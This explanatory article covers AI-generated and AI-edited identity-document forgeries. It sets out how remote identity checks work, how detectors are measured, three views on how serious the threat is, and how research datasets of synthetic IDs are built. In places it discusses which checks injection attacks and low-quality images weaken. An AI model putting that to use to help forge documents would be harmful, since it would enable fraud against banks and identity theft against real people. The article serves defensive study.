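# AI-edited and AI-generated identity documents: how real they look, how they are misused and how forgeries are caught

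## Identity documents, remote checks and AI image editing

An identity document is an official record of who someone is, such as a passport, a national identity card or a driving licence. A clerk or border guard can tilt a document, feel it and look at it against the light, but many checks now happen online. Someone opening a bank account from home photographs a document with a phone and takes a selfie, which software or a remote employee then accepts or refuses. Banks use this process, called remote identity verification, to meet their "know your customer" (KYC) duty to establish who their customers are.

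A remote check relies on a picture of the document, and pictures have become easy to change. Multimodal AI models, which handle both text and images, can take a photograph of a card and a written instruction and return the card with a different name, date or portrait. They can also produce a card that no authority ever issued. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the image models available on 1 October 2026. The models' makers advertise legible text in many languages, edits to a chosen region, and faces that stay the same from one picture to the next. These features are useful to designers, but also to anyone who needs a plausible false record.

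Researchers use the same abilities to build test data without exposing anyone's identity documents. A synthetic document is a software-made document image that contains no real person's data. It becomes a forgery when someone passes it off as genuine.

### What an identity document consists of

The template of an identity document consists of the background, printed labels, emblems and field positions, which are the same for all holders. The variable fields contain each holder's name, dates, document number, portrait and signature. Issuing authorities add these details to a blank document in a step called personalisation. The Council of the European Union's *PRADO Glossary* (2022), a dictionary for people who do not check documents every day, lists six personalisation techniques, including inkjet printing and laser engraving.

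Passports and many identity cards repeat some of the visible data in a machine-readable zone (MRZ), a block of letters, digits and "<" signs in a typeface that scanners read easily. A passport has two lines of 44 characters at the foot of the data page, and an identity card the size of a bank card has three lines of 30 on the back. A checker can quickly compare the MRZ with the printed data, which will not match if someone has altered the printed birth date but left the MRZ alone. A match is much weaker evidence that the document is genuine, because the layout of the zone follows a public international standard.

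Identity documents also have features designed to make copying hard. An examiner needs a particular technique to check each one, and most of these techniques require the physical document. The last column of the table below follows from what a camera can record in one photo under ordinary light.

| Part of the document | How an examiner tests it | What one phone photo keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, text, portrait | Reading; comparison with a specimen | Nearly all of it |
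| Machine-readable zone | Optical reading; comparison with the printed data | All of it, if the right side is in view |
| Fine-line patterns and microprint | Magnifying glass | Some, depending on focus and compression |
| Holograms and colour-shifting ink | Tilting | One frozen view |
| Raised printing and embossing | Touch; light from the side | At most a faint shadow |
| Fluorescent inks and fibres | Ultraviolet lamp | Little or nothing |
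| Watermark in the paper | Light from behind | Little or nothing |
| Chip | Electronic reader; digital signature | Nothing |

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on document forgery, compares ways of capturing a document. A flatbed scan at 300 to 1,200 dots per inch preserves microprinting and security patterns. A phone photo has perspective distortion, uneven light, blur and compression, but it also contains sensor noise that a forensic program can use. Video captures movement, so a checker can watch a hologram change as the applicant tilts the card.

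Forged identity documents can be judged by two standards of realism. Visual fidelity is how closely an image resembles a real document, to the eye or on an image-similarity measure. Forensic authenticity is how well it matches the material and printing traits that an examiner would test for in a genuine document. Vinogradov (2026) explains in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* that offset printing, dye sublimation and laser engraving each leave a distinct texture. An image can have the right layout and colours without any of these textures, but a poor enough photograph of a genuine document will lack them too. Vinogradov argues that below a certain image quality, neither people nor software can reliably tell whether any document is genuine. A service that accepts blurred photographs therefore loses much of the evidence it could use to detect forgeries.

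### From capture to decision

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the procedure for federal agencies, and private firms may also adopt it. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) divides the procedure into resolution, validation, verification and enrolment.

Identity resolution means singling out one person. The service collects one or two documents and a few core details, normally a name, a date of birth, an address and a government-issued number, such as a passport number.

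Validation covers both the document and its data. The applicant photographs the document during the session, and software or a trained employee checks the image for the right format, security features and signs of tampering. If the document has a machine-readable zone or a barcode, the software must compare it with the printed text. The software must also look for evidence that a physical document was in front of the camera, a test called document liveness. Separately, the service checks the core details against an authoritative source, such as a state's motor vehicle department, or against a regulated data provider. Because this lookup does not depend on the picture, a flawless image of a licence can still fail it if the details match no record.

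Verification establishes whether the document belongs to the applicant. Usually a program or an employee compares the selfie with the portrait on the document, and a liveness test checks that a living face is in front of the camera. The reliability of the comparison depends on the earlier validation of the document. If a forger changed the portrait, the selfie may match it, but the match is then no evidence that the applicant is the person the authority originally registered.

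If all these steps succeed, the service enrols the applicant and sends a notice to a validated address, with instructions for anyone who did not apply. A human reviewer may examine doubtful cases. The service's software may also resize and recompress the image during the process, and Das and colleagues warn that this can alter the traces that forensic detectors rely on.

### Presentation and injection attacks

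A false document image can enter this process at the camera or after it. In a presentation attack, someone shows a forged, printed or on-screen document to a genuine camera. The camera works as intended, and its picture tends to carry marks of the object's origin. A screen produces moiré, the wavy interference between its pixel grid and the camera's, and a printed copy shows the printer's dot pattern.

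In an injection attack, someone feeds a manipulated image into the system in place of a camera capture. Temoshok and colleagues place the insertion between the capture device and the server or employee's workstation that does the comparison. The image may never have been printed or shown on a screen, so it may lack moiré and printer dots. Das and colleagues conclude that a program trained to spot recaptured screens and prints may fail on a fully digital forgery. They also describe attacks at later stages, on the stored score or the reply the system sends out, but those are ordinary computer intrusions that need no forged document.

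Temoshok and colleagues define a presentation attack in terms of biometric capture, such as of faces or fingerprints, and cover documents under "document presence checks". The document-forgery literature also applies the term to documents, and that wider sense is more useful here.

According to NIST, live capture and liveness tests partly protect against injection. They make the attack harder, because the false image must both reach the channel and pass the liveness test, but they do not cover every case. NIST's guidelines therefore also require services to look for signs that the image did not come from a genuine sensor, analyse everything submitted for manipulation, and exchange data only over authenticated channels. Having an employee on a live video call does not remove the problem, because the employee also sees only what arrives through the channel.

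### How a model edits a picture

Most current image generators use diffusion, a method that makes pictures by removing noise. Companies disclose few details of their commercial models, but the general procedure is well known.

An encoder first compresses the source picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent representation. In the original Stable Diffusion, an openly released model from 2022, a 512 by 512 pixel picture became a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell. The grid holds one forty-eighth as many numbers as the original picture, and each cell represents a patch of eight by eight pixels. A second encoder turns the written instruction into numbers.

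The generating network has learned its task from pictures that engineers spoiled on purpose. Call the encoded picture z₀ and some random noise ε. Training mixes them in varying proportions:

zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

When aₜ is close to 1, the picture is almost clean, and when it is close to 0, the picture is almost all noise. The network receives the mixture zₜ, the noise level and the encoded text, and estimates the noise ε. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. To make a picture, the program starts from noise and removes the estimated noise step by step. The instruction guides every estimate, and for an edit the source picture does too. A decoder then turns the finished grid into pixels. Some multimodal models instead produce an image as a sequence of coded patches, much as a language model produces words, but their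 output also consists of new pixels.

This explains why an instruction to change only the birth date can alter the emblem. The model generates a whole new picture that fits both the source and the instruction, rather than replacing eight digits in the file. The other areas come out similar because the source image guides the generation. Fine detail is reproduced least accurately, since a line of microprint may be thinner than one cell of the grid, and the decoder then has to fill in plausible strokes from a few numbers.

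In inpainting, the user or the program marks one region of an image with a mask, and the model regenerates that region. The rest is meant to stay unchanged. In a common version, the program overwrites everything outside the mask with the encoded original at each step. The decoder still rebuilds the full picture at the end, so small changes outside the mask are possible.

Vinogradov observed such changes when models replaced portraits on real documents and plastic cards. The models altered areas beyond the target even with a mask in place. They smoothed background patterns, made microtext unreadable, added symbols that no authentic document contains and sometimes changed the texture of the entire card. One expert inspected a small set of chosen examples, so the study shows that the tested models can make unintended changes, but not how often. Makers of newer models advertise edits that preserve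 the surroundings, but Wu and colleagues rightly treat this as a vendor's claim until someone tests it on the task in question.

Older software for filling in documents draws a name onto a blank template in a fixed typeface at fixed coordinates. Every pixel outside the text box stays identical to the template, and the same name gives the same result each time. A generative model, by contrast, normally starts from new random noise, so running the same instruction twice gives two different pictures. Crude manual editing tends to leave a wrong font weight, uneven spacing or a break in the background around the new text, according to Das and colleagues, whereas a learned model matches font and background better and may instead leave traces in the image noise.

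### Measuring a detector

A forgery detector usually gives each image a score and rejects those that score above a threshold set by its operator. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector wrongly accepts as genuine, which puts the service at risk. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine documents that it wrongly rejects, which inconveniences or harms honest applicants. Both measures come from an international standard for testing presentation attack detection.

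Suppose a detector gives each of twenty images a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The ten genuine documents receive 4, 9, 13, 18, 22, 27, 36, 42, 53 and 61. The ten forgeries receive 25, 31, 48, 57, 68, 74, 80, 87, 91 and 97. The system rejects any image that scores at or above the threshold.

| Threshold | Forgeries accepted | APCER | Genuine documents rejected | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 4 of 10 | 40% |
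| 45 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 65 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

The rows show the same detector at different thresholds. A strict threshold stops nine out of ten forgeries but rejects four out of ten honest people, while a lenient one rejects no honest people but lets through four out of ten forgeries. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are equal, here 20%. Researchers like it because it summarises the trade-off in one number, but a bank has no reason to operate at that threshold. Published tests therefore often fix the APCER and report the resulting BPCER. BPCER10, BPCER20 and BPCER100 are the rates of wrongly rejected documents when the detector lets through 10%, 5% and 1% of attacks. In the example, BPCER10 is 40%.

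Temoshok and colleagues set limits on the same two errors under other names. Automated document validation may accept at most 10% of fraudulent documents and reject at most 10% of genuine ones. If a detector's two error rates are equal at a value above 10%, no threshold can meet both limits, because lowering one rate raises the other. This is the case for the invented detector. The limits are also fairly loose, since a system can meet them and still accept one forgery in ten. This is one reason the guidelines do not rely on the document image alone.

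Error rates also don't account for how rare forgeries may be. If one applicant in 1,000 submits a forgery, the hypothetical detector at its middle threshold turns away about 200 honest applicants for every 1,000 and has an 80% chance of catching the forger. An APCER also applies only to the kind of attack tested. If a detector stops 95% of photographed screens, that result doesn't measure how well it detects injected images.

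### Synthetic documents and synthetic identities

The word "synthetic" has a second use in this field, which often causes confusion. Synthetic identity fraud means inventing a person from a mix of real and false data, such as a real government number with a made-up name and birth date, and then borrowing money or claiming benefits in that person's name. It is called synthetic because the person is invented, and it may not involve any AI-made images. Synthetic documents in research datasets, by contrast, are not used to defraud anyone. An altered licence that carries a real victim's details is a forgery used for ordinary identity theft, since the person on it exists.

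NIST lists evidence falsification and synthetic identity fraud as separate threats and recommends different defences for each. For falsified evidence, it recommends validating the document's security features and checking the core details with a reliable source. For invented people, it recommends the same check of core details, a comparison of the applicant's face or other biometric data, and a search of death records. A better forgery detector helps against falsified documents but can be useless against an invented person who holds a genuine document obtained by deceit.

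The distinction matters for the large sums cited in discussions of AI forgery. Das and colleagues, for example, include the cost of synthetic identity fraud, more than $35 billion a year worldwide, among their reasons for studying forged documents. That figure estimates losses to invented people, so it does not measure what forged document images cost.

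## Three views of how dangerous AI-made documents are

Nobody has a reliable figure for the harm that forged document images cause. Researchers instead judge the danger from evidence such as what image models can draw, what identity checks examine and a few known frauds, and they reach different conclusions. Some hold that AI has made forgery, once a skilled craft, something many people can do, so a document's appearance no longer proves anything. Vinogradov thinks people overestimate the threat from general image models, because these models imitate a document's design but not the manufactured object. Researchers who build datasets stress that defenders need synthetic documents, since privacy law keeps most real ones out of research.

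The three views are closer than they sound. Supporters of each make concessions, and much of the remaining disagreement is about who a fake document has to fool.

### Forgery without the craft

Das and colleagues classify forgeries by what the forger needs to know. Showing a screen to the camera or typing over a field takes little skill and tends to leave obvious traces. Moving a portrait or a line of text between two documents of the same type takes knowledge of the design and leaves subtler traces. With these older methods, forgeries that were harder to detect were also harder to make. Das and colleagues think this is no longer true with generative AI. Based on expert judgement rather than measurement, they rate the skill needed to generate a complete document as low to moderate and the difficulty of detecting one as very high.

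They also point out that a generated document has no genuine card underneath, so an injected image has no traces of a tampered or copied object. A detector then has to check whether the layout follows the official design and whether the fields agree with one another.

Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion more cautiously, arguing that the risk depends on more than realism. An image does harm when someone accepts it as proof, and even a visibly flawed one can convince a recipient who trusts the apparent sender. A fake payment screenshot, for example, costs a company money only if the accounts department believes it instead of checking the transaction records.

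On this account, image models matter because they make plausible pictures easy to produce and correct. They also weaken the common precaution of asking for another picture when one looks doubtful, because a model can keep the same face and design through a whole series. If all the pictures derive from the same reference images, their agreement proves very little. Wu and colleagues conclude that an image may start a request, but an important decision should depend on authenticated records. This holds even if most AI forgeries are bad, because a bank that relies on the picture alone is safe only if nearly every forger makes a visible mistake.

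The credit-reporting company Experian has given a blunter warning about AI-made documents in mortgage lending, reported in *Experian’s fraud chief says AI documents ‘near impossible’ to detect* (Tchetchenian, 2026). Experian sells fraud-prevention services, so it has a commercial interest in raising the alarm. Mortgage paperwork may also lack the security features of a passport. Das and colleagues cite an Indian survey by Experian and the research firm Forrester, in which 69% of organisations considered their KYC systems inadequate against AI-generated identity documents. This result measures companies' concern rather than the amount of fraud.

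Das and colleagues concede that the forgeries still have flaws. Models produce mismatched fonts, overlapping characters, incomplete background patterns and blurred edges around a new portrait. They have particular trouble with non-Latin scripts. In 200 attempts to replace text on identity cards, the models formed the characters properly in 98% of English fields, but in only 12% of Chinese and 6% of Bengali ones. Detectors can look for these errors, at least until the models improve, but malformed characters would rarely help them catch a forged English-language licence.

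In April 2026 two Chinese news outlets, Jiemian News and ThePaper, tested conversational edits that changed portraits, names and dates on images of identity documents. Wu and colleagues concede that such public reports cannot show how reliably current models make these edits, how many people attempt them or how often people misuse the models.

### A design without the object

Vinogradov starts from the fact that identity documents are manufactured objects. Iridescent ink, for example, has a grainy glitter even under ordinary light, which a program that draws only the overall pattern will miss. In Vinogradov's tests, the models reproduced the general layout and colours but not this kind of detail.

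Vinogradov thinks many people still find the results convincing because they are used to looking at faces, not documents. Most people see faces every day and quickly notice skin that is too smooth or a face that is too symmetrical. Few have ever studied the printing on a driving licence, so they may accept a fake document that is no better made than a fake face they would reject. Vinogradov thinks this helps explain the many LinkedIn posts claiming that AI can easily produce realistic identity documents.

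This is a good reason not to trust impressed viewers to judge whether a document is forensically authentic. But banks still have reason to worry, because some of the people who check documents may be no better at it than those viewers.

*IDSPACE* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports flaws in documents made by image models. It compares the output of two OpenAI models with that of its own generator, which makes synthetic documents for testing identity checks. GPT-4o moved some fields and left the expiry date unchanged. GPT-Image-1 replaced all the personal details but altered the background so much that a person could easily notice. Neither matched the fonts. These errors are much cruder than missing ink texture, but they also come from older models. By October 2026 OpenAI offered GPT Image 2.5, which it advertised as better at following instructions and rendering text, so newer models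 may not make the same layout errors. Vinogradov's claim, published in January 2026, is also limited to models in their "current out-of-the-box form".

Vinogradov makes three large concessions. Poor photographs hide the details an examiner would use. A determined forger can process a generated image further to disguise some of its digital look. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, has described cases in which manipulated documents passed real checks. Vinogradov infers that some services check mainly general appearance, which people with minimal technical expertise can already imitate using current models.

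Das and colleagues would agree with nearly all of that. Vinogradov's claim that the threat is limited applies to services that examine materials and texture. The argument also works better for some documents than for others. Das and colleagues observe that some identity cards are printed on standard plastic without holograms or special inks, so a model has fewer physical features to get wrong.

### Synthetic documents as a defence

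Researchers need many examples of genuine and forged documents to build or test a forgery detector. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2024) say in *IDNet* that most public collections contain fewer than 1,000 distinct documents and few realistic kinds of fraud. One larger collection blurs the portraits, which makes it useless for studying swapped or blended faces. Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) say in *FantasyID* that authorities restrict both tampering with official documents and publishing personal data, so they invented their own card designs.

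Collecting real documents is slow and expensive. Xie and colleagues give the example of the US General Services Administration, which recruited 3,991 people to test whether commercial identity checks work equally well for five racial and ethnic groups. The participants photographed their own documents and faces. Every additional group or document type requires more recruits, and minority groups, for whom fairness matters most, are often underrepresented. With synthetic documents, a tester can choose the mix of groups and document types in advance and repeat the test without exposing anyone's real documents.

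People clearly want such material. Users had downloaded IDNet's files more than 11,000 times by 2026, but that total adds up downloads of eight separate parts, so there were probably far fewer users.

Korshunov and colleagues still share the alarm of Das and colleagues about AI forgery, which is why they want better test data. They warn that current tools can produce realistic-looking forgeries within minutes, and they call the attacks they simulated easy to perform.

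The more realistic dataset builders make a document, the better it works as both a test and a forgery. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that accurate imitation of many real documents "amounts to counterfeit documents", and say that exact replication is not their aim. They still want their images to resemble real documents closely, with a structural similarity score above 0.85, where 1 means identical. Xie and colleagues accept that criminals might misuse their generator. They limit the realism of its output, for example by leaving out working barcodes, and use only artificial portraits. The lack of a working barcode will stop a forgery at a service that scans barcodes, but it gives less protection where a clerk only looks at the picture.

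Vinogradov, by contrast, objects that these datasets are not realistic enough. The "genuine" documents in IDNet are digital images that no authority ever printed, and some other collections use laminated laser prints. Such images are useful for training software to find a name or read a date, but less useful for training it to recognise real security printing. Das and colleagues report that synthetic images can look plausible and still be poor training material.

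Xie and colleagues have a partial answer. Besides visual similarity, they measure whether existing detectors give the same verdict on a synthetic document as on its counterpart in a target collection, which is closer to what a tester needs. However, the target collections in their experiments were themselves research mock-ups, so the results do not establish that detectors would give the same verdicts on synthetic documents as on the documents people carry.

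### Who has to be fooled?

Researchers disagree partly over what counts as looking real. Each group tends to apply a different standard, depending on whether it has in mind a document that must get past a casual viewer, a piece of software or a document examiner.

| Judge | What makes a forgery convincing | Where this standard appears |
|---|---|---|
| Casual viewer | Plausible layout, readable text and a natural face | Press tests and social media posts |
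| Software | A score on the accepting side of a threshold | Detector tests by Das and colleagues and by Korshunov and colleagues |
| Examiner | The right printing texture, fine patterns and security features | Vinogradov's inspection |

Researchers can disagree about whether AI can forge identity documents even when they are describing the same image. If a model changes the birth date on a photograph of a driving licence, for example, the result may satisfy a hotel clerk and pass one automated check, but fail another and look obviously fake to an examiner who magnifies it.

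Software is an especially inconsistent standard because programs check different things. A program that only reads the text and compares it with the machine-readable zone will accept any forgery in which the two match, while one that examines image noise may reject the same file. A similarity score compares brightness, contrast and structure, so one wrong digit in a birth date will hardly affect it, even though changing that digit may be the forgery's entire purpose.

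These views conflict partly because they apply different standards. Vinogradov can be right that the tested models do not reproduce a manufactured document even if Wu and colleagues are also right that nobody should open an account because a picture looks good. Wu and colleagues' point matters more for remote identity verification, because an examiner's ability to spot a forgery protects a service only if the service uses an examiner, or comparably capable software, and receives an image good enough to examine.

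Images still have some value as evidence, though. Wu and colleagues warn that people may also dismiss genuine pictures because they suspect AI made them, and in an identity check that means turning away honest applicants.

### The facts in dispute

The remaining disagreements are about facts, starting with how quickly the models are improving. If newer models reproduce small text and fine patterns as well as layout, Vinogradov's argument will apply to fewer documents and fewer checks. Settling this requires comparing current models' output with genuine documents, under the conditions in which services receive images, because advertisements for new models and tests of old ones are not sufficient evidence.

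It is also unclear what those services examine. Vinogradov infers from successful frauds that some check little more than appearance, but those cases do not show how common weak checks are. It also matters whether stronger checks would work. Das and colleagues found none of the nine public models and detectors they tested reliable enough to use alone, which supports their alarm, but a commercial system trained on real documents might do better.

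It is also unclear how much criminals rely on generative AI. Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, describes OnlyFake as a site that let anyone make realistic fake IDs with AI. Vinogradov suspects that it relied mainly on ready-made templates and ordinary image editing, and less on generative AI. If so, we can learn less about image models from the best-known case of AI forgery than its reputation suggests. Wu and colleagues cite the identity-verification company Entrust, which classified 57% of the document fraud it detected between September 2023 and August 2024 as digital forgery, but that category does not separate generative AI from older editing software.

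The dataset builders don't yet know whether a detector trained on synthetic documents will catch forgeries of real ones. If it does, releasing the data helps defenders in a way that privacy law otherwise makes difficult, but if it doesn't, the main benefit shrinks while the risk of misuse remains.

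## How researchers make synthetic documents, and the safeguards they use

### Why real documents are scarce

Privacy law keeps most real identity documents out of research. Boned, Talarmain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Synthetic dataset of ID and Travel Documents* that EU data protection law allows a team to publish real identity documents only if the holders explicitly consent. Few holders have a reason to agree, because they can't take back a passport scan once strangers have downloaded it.

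Forgeries are scarce too. According to Boned and colleagues, genuine documents greatly outnumber forged ones, and fraudsters' methods vary so much that past forgeries may be a poor guide to the next one. Das and colleagues describe the opposite imbalance, with plenty of attacks and few genuine documents. The balance can depend on who collects the documents. A verification company sees mostly honest applicants. A laboratory can photograph one printed copy dozens of times and count each photograph as an attack, but it cannot produce genuine documents.

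Even a company with real documents may have to make its own forgeries. IDnow, which sells identity checks and worked with Boned and colleagues, collected 1,900 genuine documents that had passed through its service. It made most of the 1,900 forged counterparts itself by copying text between fields and swapping portraits.

Generative AI does not solve the shortage by itself, because training a model from scratch to generate identity documents requires many images of them. Guan and colleagues mention an earlier project that needed more than 2,000 images for each class. Most teams therefore start with a template and automate the creation of its contents. Their pipelines differ in how much manual work they require and in whether the template imitates an official design.

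### A worked example with medical and tax forms

The steps are easiest to follow in a pipeline that makes ordinary paperwork. Extend, which sells document-reading software, built *RealDocBench* (Joshi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) to test how accurately such software finds a particular value on a messy page. It contains 1,356 questions about 581 documents, including mortgage papers, insurance applications and patient intake forms. Most of the material is real and comes from public archives. But completed medical and tax forms contain private information, so the team filled in a blank form when it had no real example it could republish.

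First, a vision model reads the blank form and lists its fields and the type of answer each requires. A second pass identifies how people normally complete the form, including where they sign, how many boxes they tick and whether they write by hand. The pipeline then generates several fictional people for each form. Each person's names, dates and medical or financial details must be consistent with one another, and the identifiers are obvious placeholders, such as telephone numbers beginning with 555.

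If the file has fillable fields, ordinary code enters the answers without changing the printed form. Otherwise, OpenAI's image-editing model GPT Image 2 draws entries that look handwritten or stamped. Like any edit by an image model, this can also change printed labels or ruled lines.

In the last step, a vision-language model, which can compare images and describe them in words, checks the finished page against the original blank for such changes. It scores whether the labels, borders and lines are intact, whether the values are plausible, whether only the intended boxes are ticked, and whether the handwriting looks real. The pipeline refills any page on which the image model altered the form. An exact pixel comparison would be much less useful, because an image model can change pixels all over a page without changing anything that matters to a reader.

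The method also supplies the answer key. The intended birth date is already on record, so nobody has to read it off the page and enter it, which saves a lot of work. But the screening model only checks that a value is plausible. If the image model writes 1968 for someone born in 1986, the page may pass even though it no longer matches the answer key. Joshi and colleagues say that these pages need "substantially less manual verification" than the others, but some checking is still wise.

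Small print is another likely weak point. In one benchmark example, Extend's strongest system misread two codes in a small box on a medical form. A screening model with the same difficulty could miss a changed code. Joshi and colleagues also concede that invented entries may lack the odd handwriting and data-entry mistakes of real ones.

The pipeline is fairly harmless because anyone can already obtain the blank forms. By contrast, Guan and colleagues say that good blank templates of real identity documents are generally unavailable, and issuing authorities have good reason to keep it that way. A team that wants synthetic passports must therefore imitate an official design or invent its own.

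### Imitating official designs

Boned and colleagues used the simplest method to build their collection, SIDTD. They started from MIDV-2020, an earlier public set of 1,000 invented documents of ten European types, and treated these as genuine. Their software then altered single fields, either by moving a field from one document to another, slightly out of place, or by erasing some text and rewriting it in a different typeface. This produced 1,222 forged images. The team printed and laminated 191 of them, and colleagues filmed these with their own phones, producing 7,214 video frames with varied backgrounds and lighting.

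The team wanted forgeries that a person could spot fairly easily, because the aim was to teach software to recognise the simplest and most common kinds. This keeps the risk of misuse low, but it also makes the test easy. Four of the five neural networks tested separated altered from unaltered images in SIDTD with more than 96% accuracy. On IDnow's private collection, the same four reached only 64% to 83%, and the fifth did little better than chance on both. The private documents came from a wider range of countries and types, and customers had captured them however they liked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using real documents. The gap is still a good reason not to expect software that scores 99% on SIDTD to do as well on documents from a bank's customers.

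The pipeline behind IDNet, the collection by Guan and colleagues, automates much more. The collection covers 20 document types, half American and half European. For each type, the pipeline removes the personal details from one sample to make a template. A language model supplies names and addresses, while rules keep the details consistent, so that the birth date fits the apparent age in the portrait and the expiry date fits the issue date. An automated search then adjusts the lettering until a test document looks as much like the sample as possible. People still do some of the work, such as removing unsuitable portraits and correcting templates with complicated backgrounds.

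Guan and colleagues made the collection's 837,060 images from only 5,979 artificial faces, so it is less varied than its size suggests. They put each face on all 20 document types and made seven versions of each document, one unaltered and six forged. The forgeries include moved or rewritten text, unsuitable replacement portraits, and morphs, which blend two people's faces into one. The computing cost about $69.

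The range of designs mattered more than the number of images. Guan and colleagues trained a detector to find morphed faces on West Virginia driving licences. It was 98.65% accurate on those licences but only 50.55% accurate on Arizona licences, about the same as guessing. Detectors of altered text failed in a similar way. The detectors had apparently learned what one document looks like, so a service that accepts documents from many places would need examples of each.

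IDNet's images are purely digital, so they lack the traces of a camera, printer or screen. Syn-IDPASS, a 2025 collection described in Das and colleagues' survey, partly fills this gap. Its 9,000 images show synthetic passports for three European nationalities, built to the international passport standard, and include printed and on-screen copies. But it has no digital edits, so a team that wants to study both these copies and digital edits has to combine collections.

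### Matching how detectors behave

Xie and colleagues, several of whom had worked on IDNet, found that detectors often classified an original document differently from an IDNet-style copy with the same name and portrait. A bank that used such copies to choose between two detectors could easily pick the worse one.

Their generator, IDSPACE, therefore tries to preserve the verdicts as well as the appearance. It needs a few documents from the collection that it is to imitate, and one or more detectors trained on that collection. For each sample document, it makes a synthetic twin with the same personal details. It then scores the way it drew the twins, called θ here, with a weighted sum:

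J(θ) = λ₀ · S(θ) + λ₁ · C₁(θ) + … + λₗ · Cₗ(θ)

S is the average visual similarity between the originals and their twins. C₁ is the share of pairs in which the first detector gives both documents the same verdict, C₂ is the share for the second detector, and so on. The λs are weights. A detector that gives matching verdicts on nine pairs out of ten has a C of 0.9, whether or not those verdicts are correct. The program tries one way of drawing, records the score, and uses all the scores so far to choose what to try next. This search method, called Bayesian optimisation, is useful when each attempt is slow. IDNet also used it, but only to maximise visual similarity.

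Xie and colleagues tested five detectors on the originals and their twins. With IDNet's method, the detectors gave an original and its twin the same verdict in 65% of cases on average. With inpainting by an openly available diffusion model, the figure was 50%. Because about half of the originals were forgeries, a detector would reach 50% by calling every twin genuine or every twin forged. IDSPACE reached between 81% and 96%, depending on which detectors guided the search. The improvement of 15% to 45% that the paper reports is the difference between these averages, in percentage points.

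Some of this agreement is expected, because the search selects twins that suit the detector guiding it. Detectors not used in the search provide a fairer test. When one well-chosen detector guided the search, the other four agreed on 90% to 100% of pairs. With a worse guide, agreement for one detector was only 61%, below the 73% that IDNet's method achieved for it. All five detectors were also trained on the same documents, so a commercial product trained on other material might agree less often.

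The method works with as few as two sample documents. For one detector that also guided the search, two samples gave 81% agreement and 40 gave 95%. Detectors trained on IDSPACE's images were also one to eight percentage points more accurate at finding copied fields in the target collection than detectors trained on IDNet's.

The published dataset has 359,240 images of ten European document types. Nearly all are flat document images or simulated scans, and only 500 imitate the phone photographs that remote identity checks mostly receive.

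IDSPACE may be most useful to organisations that hold real documents but cannot share them. Xie and colleagues say they were motivated by the needs of the US General Services Administration and Department of Homeland Security, which have too little data for testing vendors' software because of privacy rules. Such an agency could run the search on its own premises and give outsiders only documents about invented people.

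### Invented people, invented cards and pieces of real ones

Some tests need a set of documents about one person. *FCMBench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Qifu and several research institutions, tests whether vision-language models can do the work of a credit reviewer and does not aim to test forgery detection. The team invented applicants and then produced each one's papers, such as an identity card, a bank statement and a tax certificate. A tester can therefore ask whether two documents belong to the same person, or whether the stated income fits the tax paid.

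Yang and colleagues also invented streets, government agencies and banks, and used AI-generated emblems and portraits on most of the documents. They printed the documents, and eleven people photographed them with glare, blur, cropping and other common faults. The benchmark has 5,198 images of 26 document types and 13,806 questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest among 28 models released up to February 2026, with 65 out of 100, though several newer generations have appeared since.

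FantasyID, by Korshunov and colleagues at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, uses invented cards. The team drew 13 designs in the style of documents from different countries, in ten languages, with the fine interlaced line patterns common on official cards. They printed 362 cards on plastic and captured each with two phones and an office scanner. The resulting 1,086 genuine images therefore have the marks of a real printer and a real camera or scanner. The team then swapped faces or replaced text in the captured images to imitate injection attacks, making more than 2,600 manipulated versions.

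Das and colleagues describe FakeIDet-db, a public collection made from real documents. It contains 48,400 small patches cut from Spanish identity cards, with identifying content removed. The collection accompanies FakeIDet, a forgery detector that assesses each patch separately and combines the results. FakeIDet made no errors on an earlier collection of printed and on-screen copies, but that test was easy because the "genuine" documents in that collection were laminated mock-ups.

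| Collection | Size | What counts as genuine | Forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIDTD | 1,222 forged images; 7,214 forged video frames | Invented holders, ten European types | Moved and rewritten fields |
| IDNet | 837,060 images | Invented holders, 20 US and European types | Altered text and portraits |
| Syn-IDPASS | 9,000 images | Synthetic passports, three nationalities | Printed and on-screen copies |
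| IDSPACE | 359,240 images | Invented holders, ten European types | Moved and rewritten fields |
| FantasyID | 1,086 genuine and over 2,600 manipulated images | Invented designs on printed plastic | Swapped faces, replaced text |
| FakeIDet-db | 48,400 patches | Pieces of real Spanish cards | Printed and on-screen copies |
| FCMBench | 5,198 images | Printed papers of invented applicants | None; it tests reading and reasoning |

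### What the safeguards cost

Inventing the design is the safest choice, because any service that checks whether a type of document exists should reject a card from an imaginary country. But in IDNet's experiments, a detector trained on West Virginia licences failed on Arizona ones, so a detector trained on imaginary cards cannot be expected to recognise either state's layout. FantasyID's cards also depart from the international passport standard, partly because the available portraits do not meet it. Such a collection is better suited to training detectors to spot swapped faces and pasted text, which can occur on any card.

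Obvious placeholder identifiers are much less likely than random numbers to belong to a real person, so they help keep people's actual numbers out of datasets. But software can learn to recognise placeholders, and testers cannot use invalid numbers to find out whether a service checks numbers properly. Xie and colleagues leave out working barcodes, so their documents cannot be used to test whether a service compares the barcode with the printed text.

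Using real people's faces raises the question of consent. FantasyID takes its faces from existing research collections and from 100 openly licensed photographs on Flickr. The photographer grants the copyright licence, which does not mean that the person pictured agreed to appear on a mock identity card. IDNet and IDSPACE avoid this problem by using only artificial faces. Korshunov and colleagues object that artificial faces bias the genuine class. This is a serious concern for any detector designed to find AI-generated content, because every "genuine" card would contain some.

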